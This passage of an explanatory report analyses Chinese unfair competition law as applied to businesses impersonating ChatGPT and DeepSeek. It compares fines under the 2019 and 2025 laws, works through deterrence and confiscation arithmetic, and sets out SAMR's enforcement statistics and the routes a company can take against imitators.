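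### The range for each kind of conduct

The table gives the fines in yuan under both versions of the law. The figures come from the law firm Lifang & Partners' side-by-side comparison of the Chinese texts, *2025年《反不正当竞争法》修订内容对照表* (2025).

| Conduct | 2019 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Art. 18: up to five times illegal turnover if that is 50,000 or more, otherwise up to 250,000 | Art. 23: same amounts |
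| False advertising, or helping with it | Art. 20: 200,000 to 1 million; serious cases 1 million to 2 million | Art. 25: up to 1 million; serious cases 1 million to 2 million |
| Trade secret infringement | Art. 21: 100,000 to 1 million; serious cases 500,000 to 5 million | Art. 26: 100,000 to 1 million; serious cases 1 million to 5 million |

Illegal turnover is the amount of business a company did through the violation. The law doesn't define it, but the official rules for trademark cases count the total value of the infringing goods or the revenue from the infringement, not the profit. If a bureau used the same approach in a confusion case, a company that received 100,000 yuan from customers and kept 10,000 as profit could face a fine of up to 500,000 yuan.

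The maximum fine for confusion is never below 250,000 yuan (five times 50,000), however little a company earned. The 2019 law has no higher range of fines for serious confusion, and the bureau revokes the business licence in those cases instead.

Article 25 of the 2019 law allows leniency, for example if a business voluntarily repairs the harm it caused. Chinese law distinguishes a lighter penalty, which stays within the normal range, from a mitigated one. Shanghai's market regulator explains in its June 2025 rules that a mitigated fine can go below the statutory minimum.

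### Where the five fines fall

Qiaopin's 200,000 yuan fine was the minimum for helping with false advertising, assuming the Shanghai bureau applied Article 20 and the "Article 30" in the English translation is a mistake. The bureau apparently wanted to be as lenient as the ordinary range allowed but found no grounds for a fine below the minimum.

Min's fine was 3.6 times the minimum for trade secrets and well below the 500,000 yuan at which the range for serious cases began. The bureau's reason for choosing that figure is unclear. In May 2026 the same bureau fined Sun, the algorithm expert, 10,000 yuan less, although another company had used the material he passed on. SAMR reports no use of Min's files.

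The three impersonators received the smallest fines. Aolande's 5,000 yuan was at most 2% of what the bureau could have imposed, Boheng's 30,000 at most 12% and Shangyun's 62,692.70 at most about 25%.

Such low fines were possible because there is no minimum fine for confusion. In National Law Review's translation, SAMR describes Boheng's conduct as "misleading advertising". If the Xihu bureau had penalised it under the false advertising article instead, the fine would normally have been at least 200,000 yuan, more than six times the actual amount.

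The minimums allowed the bureaus to set such low fines, but they don't explain why all three stayed so far below the ceiling, or why Boheng's fine was six times Aolande's under the same article. Boheng's imitation was more thorough and it had paying users, which may account for some of the difference. In both cases, SAMR says only that the bureau considered the circumstances.

### The unexplained 62,692.70 yuan

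The Xuhui bureau probably calculated Shangyun's fine from another figure, such as the company's turnover, because the amount is too irregular for an official to have picked it freely. No published account gives the calculation.

The fine of 62,692.70 yuan doesn't show how large Shangyun's business was, because the formula the bureau used is unknown. The simplest guess is that the fine equaled turnover, but Article 18 also permits a fine of half of turnover or a tenth of it, which would put turnover at 125,385.40 yuan or 626,927 yuan. If the fine equaled turnover, Shangyun would have lost everything it took in and still had to cover OpenAI's charges. It would have kept nine-tenths of its revenue before costs if the fine was a tenth of turnover.

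### Whether the conduct could still have paid

Shangyun could have brought in enough to cover its fine by selling 63 yearly packages at 999.99 yuan each, or about one a day over the 64 days the conduct lasted by Kangxin Partners' dates. If customers bought only the 10-yuan trial package, it would have needed 6,270 sales.

These figures are revenue, before OpenAI's charges. Without Shangyun's actual sales and costs, they don't show whether it came out ahead.

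For someone deciding whether to copy Shangyun, the chance of being caught matters as much as the fine. If a seller who is caught pays the fine but keeps the profit, breaking the law pays on average when

profit > chance of being caught × fine

For a seller who expects to make a profit of 30,000 yuan and would face a fine the size of Shangyun's, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 48%. If bureaus catch one such seller in ten, the expected fine is about 6,269 yuan, roughly the price of six yearly packages.

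Smaller fines deter even less. One Xianyu seller charged 39 yuan for a DeepSeek installation package. At that price, Aolande could have covered its fine with 129 sales and Boheng with 770. Their own prices are unknown, but the most popular local versions on sale at the time had been downloaded more than 1,000 times.

This is the main reason to doubt that the fines deterred much. A seller could treat a 5,000 yuan fine as an advertising expense, especially if it came after the craze had passed. In its notice, SAMR describes the Aolande case as "effectively deterring illegal behavior" and makes similar claims about Boheng and Min, but it gives no figures on repeat offences or new imitations after the penalties.

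The complaint about delay is harder to assess because SAMR did not publish the decision dates. Its announcement came three years after Shangyun's conduct ended, but the Xuhui bureau may have imposed the fine much earlier. In the DeepSeek cases, the bureaus took at most about a year to reach their decisions if the conduct took place in early 2025.

Small fines can also be justified. Many of the sellers were probably small businesses, and a bureau that catches one early may need to do little more than make it stop. Very large fines could also scare off honest technicians who charge for installing DeepSeek and aren't sure how to describe their service.

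The 2019 law allowed fines that would have been a much stronger deterrent, so the low fines were the bureaus' choice. The maximum fine for confusion is always at least five times a seller's turnover, and the seller's profit can't exceed that turnover. If bureaus regularly imposed the maximum, imitation would lose money on average whenever the chance of being caught was above one in five.

Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. The number of domains imitating DeepSeek is a poor basis for one because most had hardly any visitors. Bureaus may also have penalised more imitators than the two in SAMR's February notice.

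### Taking away the profit

An offender loses more if a bureau confiscates the profit as well as imposing a fine. Article 21 of the 2019 law provided for this in trade secret cases. Article 18 provided only for confiscating unlawful goods, which is little use against a chat service, and Article 20 did not provide for confiscation.

Since July 2021, Article 28 of the Administrative Penalty Law has generally required government bodies to confiscate unlawful gains, except for money that the party must refund. SAMR reports no confiscation in any of the five cases, although it says that Aolande made "illicit profits". The Chaoyang bureau may have been unable to establish the amount, or SAMR may have left the confiscation out of its summary. If Aolande did keep its profits, the 5,000 yuan fine was a very small penalty.

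Confiscation of unlawful gains has no upper limit, so it can far exceed the fine. An earlier version of the competition law capped bribery fines at 200,000 yuan. Under that version, some companies were fined tens of thousands of yuan but lost more than 10 million through confiscation, according to *市场监督管理行政处罚“违法所得”公式要更新了*, a commentary by Han Kun lawyers 史昭君 and 严瑾丽 on a 2021 draft of SAMR's rules on unlawful gains. Practice varied from place to place on how to calculate the gains, especially on which costs to deduct.

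SAMR published the final rules on 16 January 2026, three weeks before the five cases, and they took effect on 20 March, according to MLex's *China's SAMR unveils rules on calculating illegal gains in enforcement cases* (2026). The rules define unlawful gains as the money a party obtained through the violation, and let the party deduct legitimate and necessary expenses that went directly into the business. GMT8 Press' *The Measures for Determining Illegal Gains in Administrative Penalty Cases* (2026) adds that the rules cover burden of proof and gains from making someone else's violation easier. The rule on gains from others' violations could matter to a supplier like Qiaopin, which earned its money from software and maintenance.

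Here is how a bureau might apply the rules to an invented WeChat chat service:

| | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Payments from customers | 100,000 |
| Charges for the AI model | −30,000 |
| Servers | −5,000 |
| Unlawful gains | 65,000 |

With a fine of 62,692.70 yuan and no confiscation, the operator would keep 2,307.30 yuan. If the bureau also confiscated the gains, the operator would be 62,692.70 yuan worse off than if it had never started. The example assumes that the bureau deducts both expenses. A stricter bureau might refuse to deduct one of them, which would make the confiscation larger.

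Confiscation alone would not deter anyone who expects to avoid being caught some of the time. With a profit of 30,000 yuan and a fine the size of Shangyun's, adding confiscation would lower the break-even chance of being caught from 48% to about 32%. Bureaus would still have to catch nearly a third of such sellers to deter them.

### SAMR's totals for 2025

SAMR released its annual enforcement report on 8 September 2026. 法治网's *《中国反不正当竞争执法年度报告（2025）》发布* (2026) gives the number of unfair competition cases in 2025 as 14,679. The 615 million yuan in fines and confiscations therefore averaged about 41,900 yuan a case.

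The average fine in the five February cases was about 131,500 yuan, roughly three times the national figure, but the fines for Min and Qiaopin made up most of the total. The three impersonators' fines averaged about 32,600 yuan, which is below the national figure. The law sets no minimum fine for confusion, though the maximum is high.

This comparison is only a rough guide. The national total includes confiscations and covers violations ranging from bribery to prize draws, so a few large cases could raise the average well above what a typical offender pays. News reports on the release don't define a "case", and the count may depend on the definition or cut-off date. In March 2026, GMT8 Press' *By 2025, various levels of market supervision departments had investigated and handled* (2026) reported 12,700 cases for 2025, almost 2,000 fewer.

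The trend doesn't suggest tougher penalties. In 2024, bureaus handled 14,200 cases and collected 805 million yuan, according to MLex's *China's SAMR investigates 14,200 unfair-competition cases in 2024, fines $113m* (2025). That works out at about 56,700 yuan a case, so the average fell by roughly a quarter in a year.

The number of online cases fell much more sharply, from 5,165 to 1,932, even though SAMR ran a special campaign against online unfair competition in 2025. A change in how SAMR classifies cases or a move towards warnings could explain some of the fall. But if the fall reflects less enforcement, the chance of being caught went down just as fake DeepSeek services were spreading.

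### Other costs of being caught

An order to stop can cost a company more than the fine. If its only product is a fake DeepSeek website, it loses all its future sales. A company that has already moved on to another product loses nothing, and Shangyun may have been closer to this case, since its conduct lasted only two months.

Publicity and the public credit record may hurt a company that needs customers to trust its name, but they are less of a threat to one that can start again under a new name. SAMR also keeps a list of businesses that have committed serious violations, with new rules in force since 15 July 2026. LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026) explains that the listing procedure follows a "relatively severe" penalty, and a fine of 5,000 yuan is hardly severe.

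Civil damages can be far larger than fines. China IP Law Update reports a verdict of 166 million yuan, more than 450 times Min's fine, in a trade secret case among the Supreme People's Court's typical cases of 2025. The 2019 law also allowed courts to award up to five times the ordinary damages for malicious and serious trade secret infringement. But these rules help most when a competitor has profited from the secret, and SAMR mentions no competitor in Min's case.

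The impersonators would face a lawsuit only if OpenAI or DeepSeek thought one worthwhile. OpenAI has no official service in mainland China, so it might have had little interest in pursuing a small WeChat account. In that case, the fine could be all an imitator has to pay.

Prosecution would be the strongest deterrent because it can lead to prison. It is a realistic threat to an engineer who takes valuable code to a competitor, as the 14 convictions in the Shanghai chip case showed. It seems remote for a seller whose DeepSeek installer works and whose main offence is a copied logo. A seller who takes money and delivers nothing is much more likely to be prosecuted.

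### How newer rules change the sums

The 2025 law would make little difference to the impersonators' fines, because it keeps the same amounts for confusion. It also applies those fines to anyone who helps cause the confusion or sells the resulting goods. A seller that didn't know the goods were unlawful can avoid a penalty by proving that it obtained them legally and naming the supplier.

Qiaopin could be fined less today, because ordinary false advertising no longer carries a minimum fine. In 2026, regulators in Shenzhen and Beijing fined two GEO companies 50,000 yuan each, a quarter of the old minimum. Fines that low would previously have required special grounds for leniency.

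The trade secret changes affect only the most serious cases, where the minimum fine has doubled to 1 million yuan. Min's fine would still fall within the ordinary range. In civil cases, the 2025 law lets claimants base damages on the infringer's profit without first showing that their own losses are hard to calculate. That could help the owner of a copied AI product, who may know how much the imitator sold but not how many customers it took.

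A bureau could cite a notice of 25 March 2026 from SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局) to support either a heavier or a lighter fine. In it, SAMR told bureaus to give emerging industries such as AI more protection and continue strict enforcement against confusion, false advertising and trade secret theft. SAMR also told them to correctly apply the removal of the minimum fine for false advertising, use the rules on leniency and leave businesses room to innovate.

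SAMR's new rules on penalty discretion take effect on 1 January 2027. They should make unusual fines easier to understand, because each penalty decision will have to explain how the bureau applied its benchmark. The rules divide outcomes into no penalty and mitigated, lighter, ordinary or heavier penalties. Aggravating and mitigating factors of similar weight offset each other, but if one factor clearly matters more, the bureau gives it priority.

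A business can avoid a penalty as a first-time offender only if it has not committed the same kind of violation in the previous two years, has caused only minor harm and corrects the problem promptly. The period is five years if the violation affects health or financial security and causes harm.

The new rules are partly meant to stop different places from penalising the same conduct differently, but provincial regulators will still write most of the benchmarks. Beijing and Zhejiang could therefore continue to set different fines for copying DeepSeek's website.

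## How local penalties become published examples

For each of the five cases, SAMR published the local bureau's findings, the articles it applied and the penalty. SAMR did not say how the bureau learned of the conduct, when the bureau made its decision or whether the party challenged it. The general procedure suggests what probably happened at those stages but does not confirm it.

### From a first lead to a decision

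According to AFD China's *Overview of the Anti-Unfair Competition System*, anyone can report suspected unfair competition to a bureau, which must deal with the report promptly and keep the reporter's identity confidential. If someone reports under their real name and supplies facts and evidence, the bureau must also tell them the result. The overview covers the 2025 law, but Article 16 of the 2019 law contained much the same rules.

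Bureaus also search for violations themselves. 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from Shanghai's market regulator to a member of the city's legislature, describes the process for misuse of AI. An outside monitoring organisation searches the internet on the regulator's instructions and reports what it finds. The city bureau assigns each lead to a district bureau, which reports back on what it did. The Xuhui bureau could have received the Shangyun case this way, but nothing published connects the case to this process.

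Other authorities pass on leads too. SAMR published a set of trademark cases on the same day as the AI cases. In one, translated in The National Law Review, police in the city of Pizhou wrote to the local bureau in August 2024 about 113 businesses that had bought counterfeit goods from a seller named Chen. SAMR did not explain how the AI cases began, though it remarked that officials in Aolande's case "kept abreast of current online hot topics". They may have been looking for DeepSeek imitations, but someone could also have complained.

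An antitrust case from Shanghai shows the next steps. SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局) gave the city bureau a lead about a medicine distributor, and the bureau opened a case on 30 April 2024. Investigators inspected the premises, collected evidence and recorded interviews. On 13 February 2025 the bureau sent the company a notice of the alleged facts, the proposed penalty and the reasons for it. The company could comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, but did none of these in time.

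Unfair competition cases follow a similar order, because the Administrative Penalty Law requires a bureau to tell the party what penalty it proposes and hear the party's response before deciding. Parties have a right to a formal hearing only when the penalty is heavier, so Aolande may only have had a chance to comment on its 5,000 yuan fine. SAMR does not describe any party's response.

The bureau then issues its decision and must publish the result. SAMR mentions no administrative review or lawsuit in any of the five cases, but its summaries are so short that the omission is only weak evidence that nobody challenged a fine.

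### What a company can do about an imitator

A company whose name or design someone has copied can complain to a bureau, but it also has other options.

| Route | What the company can get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to a local bureau | An order to stop and a fine | The fine goes to the state |
| Ask the platform to act | Removal of an account, page or advertisement | No compensation, and the seller may reappear elsewhere |
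| Sue | An order to stop, damages and reasonable costs | The company has to make its case in court |
| Report a crime | A police investigation and possibly a prison sentence | The conduct has to amount to a crime |

A complaint to a bureau is useful when a company knows little about its imitator, because officials can inspect accounts and question people. Their findings may also help the company if it sues later. SAMR does not say whether OpenAI or DeepSeek complained about any of the three impersonators.

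A platform can act much faster. Under Article 6 of the Interim Provisions, a platform that finds a business on its service competing unfairly must take "necessary measures" in good time. It must also keep records for at least three years from the date it acts and report to its local market regulator as required, according to the translation by China IP Law Update. The article does not list the measures or set a deadline in days. The duty begins when the platform discovers the conduct, so a complaint with screenshots and proof of the original design makes it harder for the platform to claim it did not know.

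These duties did not yet exist when Shangyun ran "ChatGPT Online". WeChat still blocked the similar "ChatGPT Portal" in February 2023 after users complained, Sixth Tone reported.

Platforms that neglect their duties can also be penalized. In December 2025, SAMR penalized the online marketplace Kuaishou Shop a total of 26.69 million yuan in fines and confiscations, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. The platform's violations included doing too little about intellectual property infringement, along with unreasonable fees and illegal advertisements, so the total does not show how large the penalty would be for failing to remove copycats alone.

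Boheng had its own website, so asking a platform to act would have been less useful against it. DeepSeek could have asked search engines to stop showing the site, but that would not have taken it offline.

A lawsuit is the only one of these routes designed to compensate the company. AFD China explains that the company can sue where the infringement took place or where the defendant is based. It cannot choose a convenient court by ordering the product online for delivery nearby. If a court has already held the imitator liable for trademark infringement, the company cannot sue again over the same act as unfair competition, so it should normally raise both claims together. Both can succeed, and Lifang & Partners (2025) reported that a Nanjing court upheld both in a case about misuse of the name of Qwen, Alibaba's AI model.

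The award may still be modest. Jiang (2026) reported in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that the social media platform in the Hangzhou writing-tool case received 100,000 yuan. A small developer might spend much of such an award on bringing the case.

The police are a realistic option if the imitator has counterfeited a registered trademark or stolen passwords. Copying an unregistered name is not normally a crime by itself.

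A company can combine these routes. It would be wise to save copies of the page before asking a platform to remove it, because a bureau or court will need to see what customers saw. Hong Kong has its own legal system, so mainland bureaus cannot deal with imitators there. Shen reported in *As DeepSeek knock-offs flourish, China curbs false trademarks capitalising on AI hype* that questionable companies bearing DeepSeek's name had appeared in the territory.

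### How a case reaches SAMR's list

SAMR has not explained how it chose the five cases, but an analysis of the Shangyun case quoted by Kangxin Partners may offer a clue. Kangxin attributes the analysis to Shanghai's city regulator, and it is almost identical to part of SAMR's own comment. If the attribution is right, the city regulator probably wrote the analysis and SAMR adopted it when selecting the case. But Kangxin may have confused the two authorities.

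Local regulators can publicise their work without SAMR. Shenzhen's bureau announced its fine for the company that invented rankings to influence chatbots, as IT之家 reported in October 2026. SAMR can bring a local decision to the attention of businesses across the country, but publication does not change the penalty.

### When the bureaus imposed the fines

None of the five penalties has a published date. All came before SAMR's announcement on 6 February 2026, and in most cases the facts also show the earliest date the penalty could have been imposed.

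| Party | Earliest likely date of the penalty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shangyun | February 2023 | Kangxin's date for the end of the conduct |
| Min | August 2024 | Date of the download |
| Aolande | Early 2025 | DeepSeek's rise to fame |
| Boheng | Early 2025 | SAMR's description of the wave of fake sites |
| Qiaopin | Unknown | No published dates |

Kangxin wrote in April 2026 that the Xuhui bureau had penalised Shangyun "recently". This barely narrows down the date of the penalty, since Kangxin may have been thinking of SAMR's announcement.

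SAMR (国家市场监督管理总局) sometimes publishes dates. On 20 August 2026, it released a set of trade secret cases, including one in which a Shanghai district bureau had fined two companies and two former employees of a competitor on 15 September 2025. The companies had used the competitor's secrets in laboratory equipment that they sold until March 2024. SAMR published the case 11 months after the penalty and about two and a half years after the sales ended. One case cannot establish how long the delay usually is, but it shows that a recent announcement can concern conduct that ended years earlier.

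The February batch is therefore poor evidence of a wave of enforcement in 2026. Shangyun's conduct had ended three years earlier, and the bureaus could have decided every case before the year began. Official publicity about AI increased that month. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published cases about unlabelled AI material on 12 February, according to Digital Policy Alert. The next day, SAMR summoned seven platform operators to discuss their promotions. CMS thinks the meeting may have concerned AI-related "red envelope" giveaways before Chinese New Year. These announcements show that regulators wanted to be seen dealing with AI, but not that companies had begun to break the law more often.

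### What SAMR wanted readers to learn

In its comments on the individual cases, translated by China IP Law Update, SAMR presents Aolande's penalty as a quick warning to other sellers and Shangyun's as a reason for businesses to compete on their own merits. In the Qiaopin case, SAMR tells suppliers and users of AI to apply the technology reasonably and reminds consumers to be careful. In Min's case, it reassures technology companies that regulators will protect their work.

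SAMR's comment on Boheng says that fake sites damaged DeepSeek's brand and that the penalty helped maintain public trust in "domestically produced technology". In the OpenAI case, it makes no similar point about the brand and refers more generally to "the goodwill of others" and the harm to consumers. OpenAI's name still received protection, but SAMR seems to have had an additional reason, the national interest, to publicise the DeepSeek cases.

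Some of the comments also promote the regulators. SAMR says, for example, that Aolande's case demonstrated officials' "responsibility and commitment to serving the people". This is a good reason to be cautious about its claims that the penalties deterred others.

The comments offer little legal guidance. Some of their lessons are obvious, such as not copying DeepSeek's website. SAMR does not discuss how prominent a disclaimer must be, what evidence shows that a foreign product is famous in China or how much a supplier has to know about its clients. The articles cited in each case are more useful to a lawyer than the comments that follow them.

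### Earlier batches on online competition

SAMR had already published similar collections that were not focused on AI. On 29 December 2024, four months after the Interim Provisions took effect, it released seven cases of unfair competition on the internet. Wininger translated two of them in *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition*.

In the first, a cosmetic surgery and dental hospital in Ningbo bought rivals' names as search keywords. The names also appeared in the titles of its advertisements, so people who clicked on what looked like a rival's link arrived at the Ningbo hospital's page. The bureau fined the hospital 50,000 yuan for causing confusion.

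The second involved Hangzhou Shantao Technology, which helped online sellers fake their sales figures. Shantao took order and delivery data from a trading platform by hacking a courier's electronic waybill system. It then sent out small gifts and entered the gifts' tracking information in the sellers' records as if it were for the goods supposedly sold. By the time of the case, it had done this 589,874 times. The bureau fined it 725,000 yuan.

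On 27 June 2025, SAMR published five cases from the platform economy. MLex's *China's SAMR reveals five cases of unfair competition in platform economy* (2025) lists data scraping, excessive returns meant to damage competitors' credit ratings, fake transactions, the use of similar trademarks and false advertising. China's legislature passed the 2025 law the same day, with new rules on taking data and on malicious returns. The cases therefore gave businesses examples of conduct that the new law would soon address more directly, although SAMR may not have planned this.

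The February 2026 batch applied familiar legal rules to a new subject. The Ningbo bureau had already applied the same article on confusion that the bureaus used in the ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases. Shantao had broken the rule against helping with false advertising, later applied to Qiaopin, and the rule against improperly obtaining trade secrets, later applied to Min.

The February batch grouped cases by technology, a looser category than the places of competition covered by the earlier batches. Qiaopin's clients used AI to reach and sort potential borrowers. Aolande and Boheng exploited demand for a famous model, and Min could have broken the same rule by downloading secret payroll software. By grouping these cases, SAMR told the AI industry that ordinary competition rules apply to it, but did not show that AI had created a new kind of offence.

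### How the courts choose their examples

SAMR and its local bureaus enforce the rules on competition and advertising, while courts decide lawsuits between businesses. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) published nine typical cases on unfair competition on 9 September 2026, during the annual publicity week for fair competition policy. The cases ranged from jewellery and batteries to livestream shopping, and one concerned AI-written articles about a rival's software. The court also released its 2025 collection to coincide with that year's publicity week, according to China IP Law Update. The timing of such releases can depend as much on the official calendar as on when the violations occurred.

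The court's examples can also settle disagreements between judges. In the jewellery case, a company had registered a business name that included the well-known brand Lukfook (六福). The first court ruled this unfair competition, but the appeal court disagreed. The Supreme People's Court took up the case and restored the first ruling. Readers learn which interpretation prevailed and why, whereas SAMR's February summaries give only the bureau's conclusion, with no argument from the other side.

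### What the police and the CAC add

The police also publish examples. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases that the Ministry of Public Security released on 18 August. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. In one case, a man in Guangxi used AI to make fake videos of a car crash involving a branded vehicle and the head of a company, hoping to attract followers. If a rival carmaker had spread the same videos, a market supervision bureau could also have treated them as commercial defamation.

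The CAC is mainly concerned with what AI services produce and what people post online. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives its results for a national campaign as of 2 September:

- more than 2,400 websites and apps dealt with
- action against more than 49,000 accounts
- more than 5.61 million pieces of content removed

These numbers are far larger than SAMR's total of 1,932 online unfair competition cases in 2025, given by 李 and 赵, but the two authorities counted different things. The CAC's campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content harmful to minors. SAMR's total covers competition offences whether or not they involved AI. It also spans a calendar year, while the CAC's figures are for a campaign still under way in September 2026.

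The counts also use different units. A single unfair competition case can involve several websites or accounts, and a bureau has to investigate before it imposes a penalty. The CAC's total for websites and apps does not show how many received a fine, a warning or an order to make changes. Removing a post can take a platform seconds, so even a very large number of removals is weak evidence of how many businesses the authorities investigated.

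Several authorities could nevertheless act against the same service. Suppose a website uses DeepSeek's logo, offers an unregistered chatbot to the public and steals its users' passwords. A local bureau could penalise the operator for confusion, the CAC could act over the missing registration, the police could investigate the theft and DeepSeek could sue. The website might then appear in both the CAC's figures and SAMR's annual total, in which case adding the two would count it twice.
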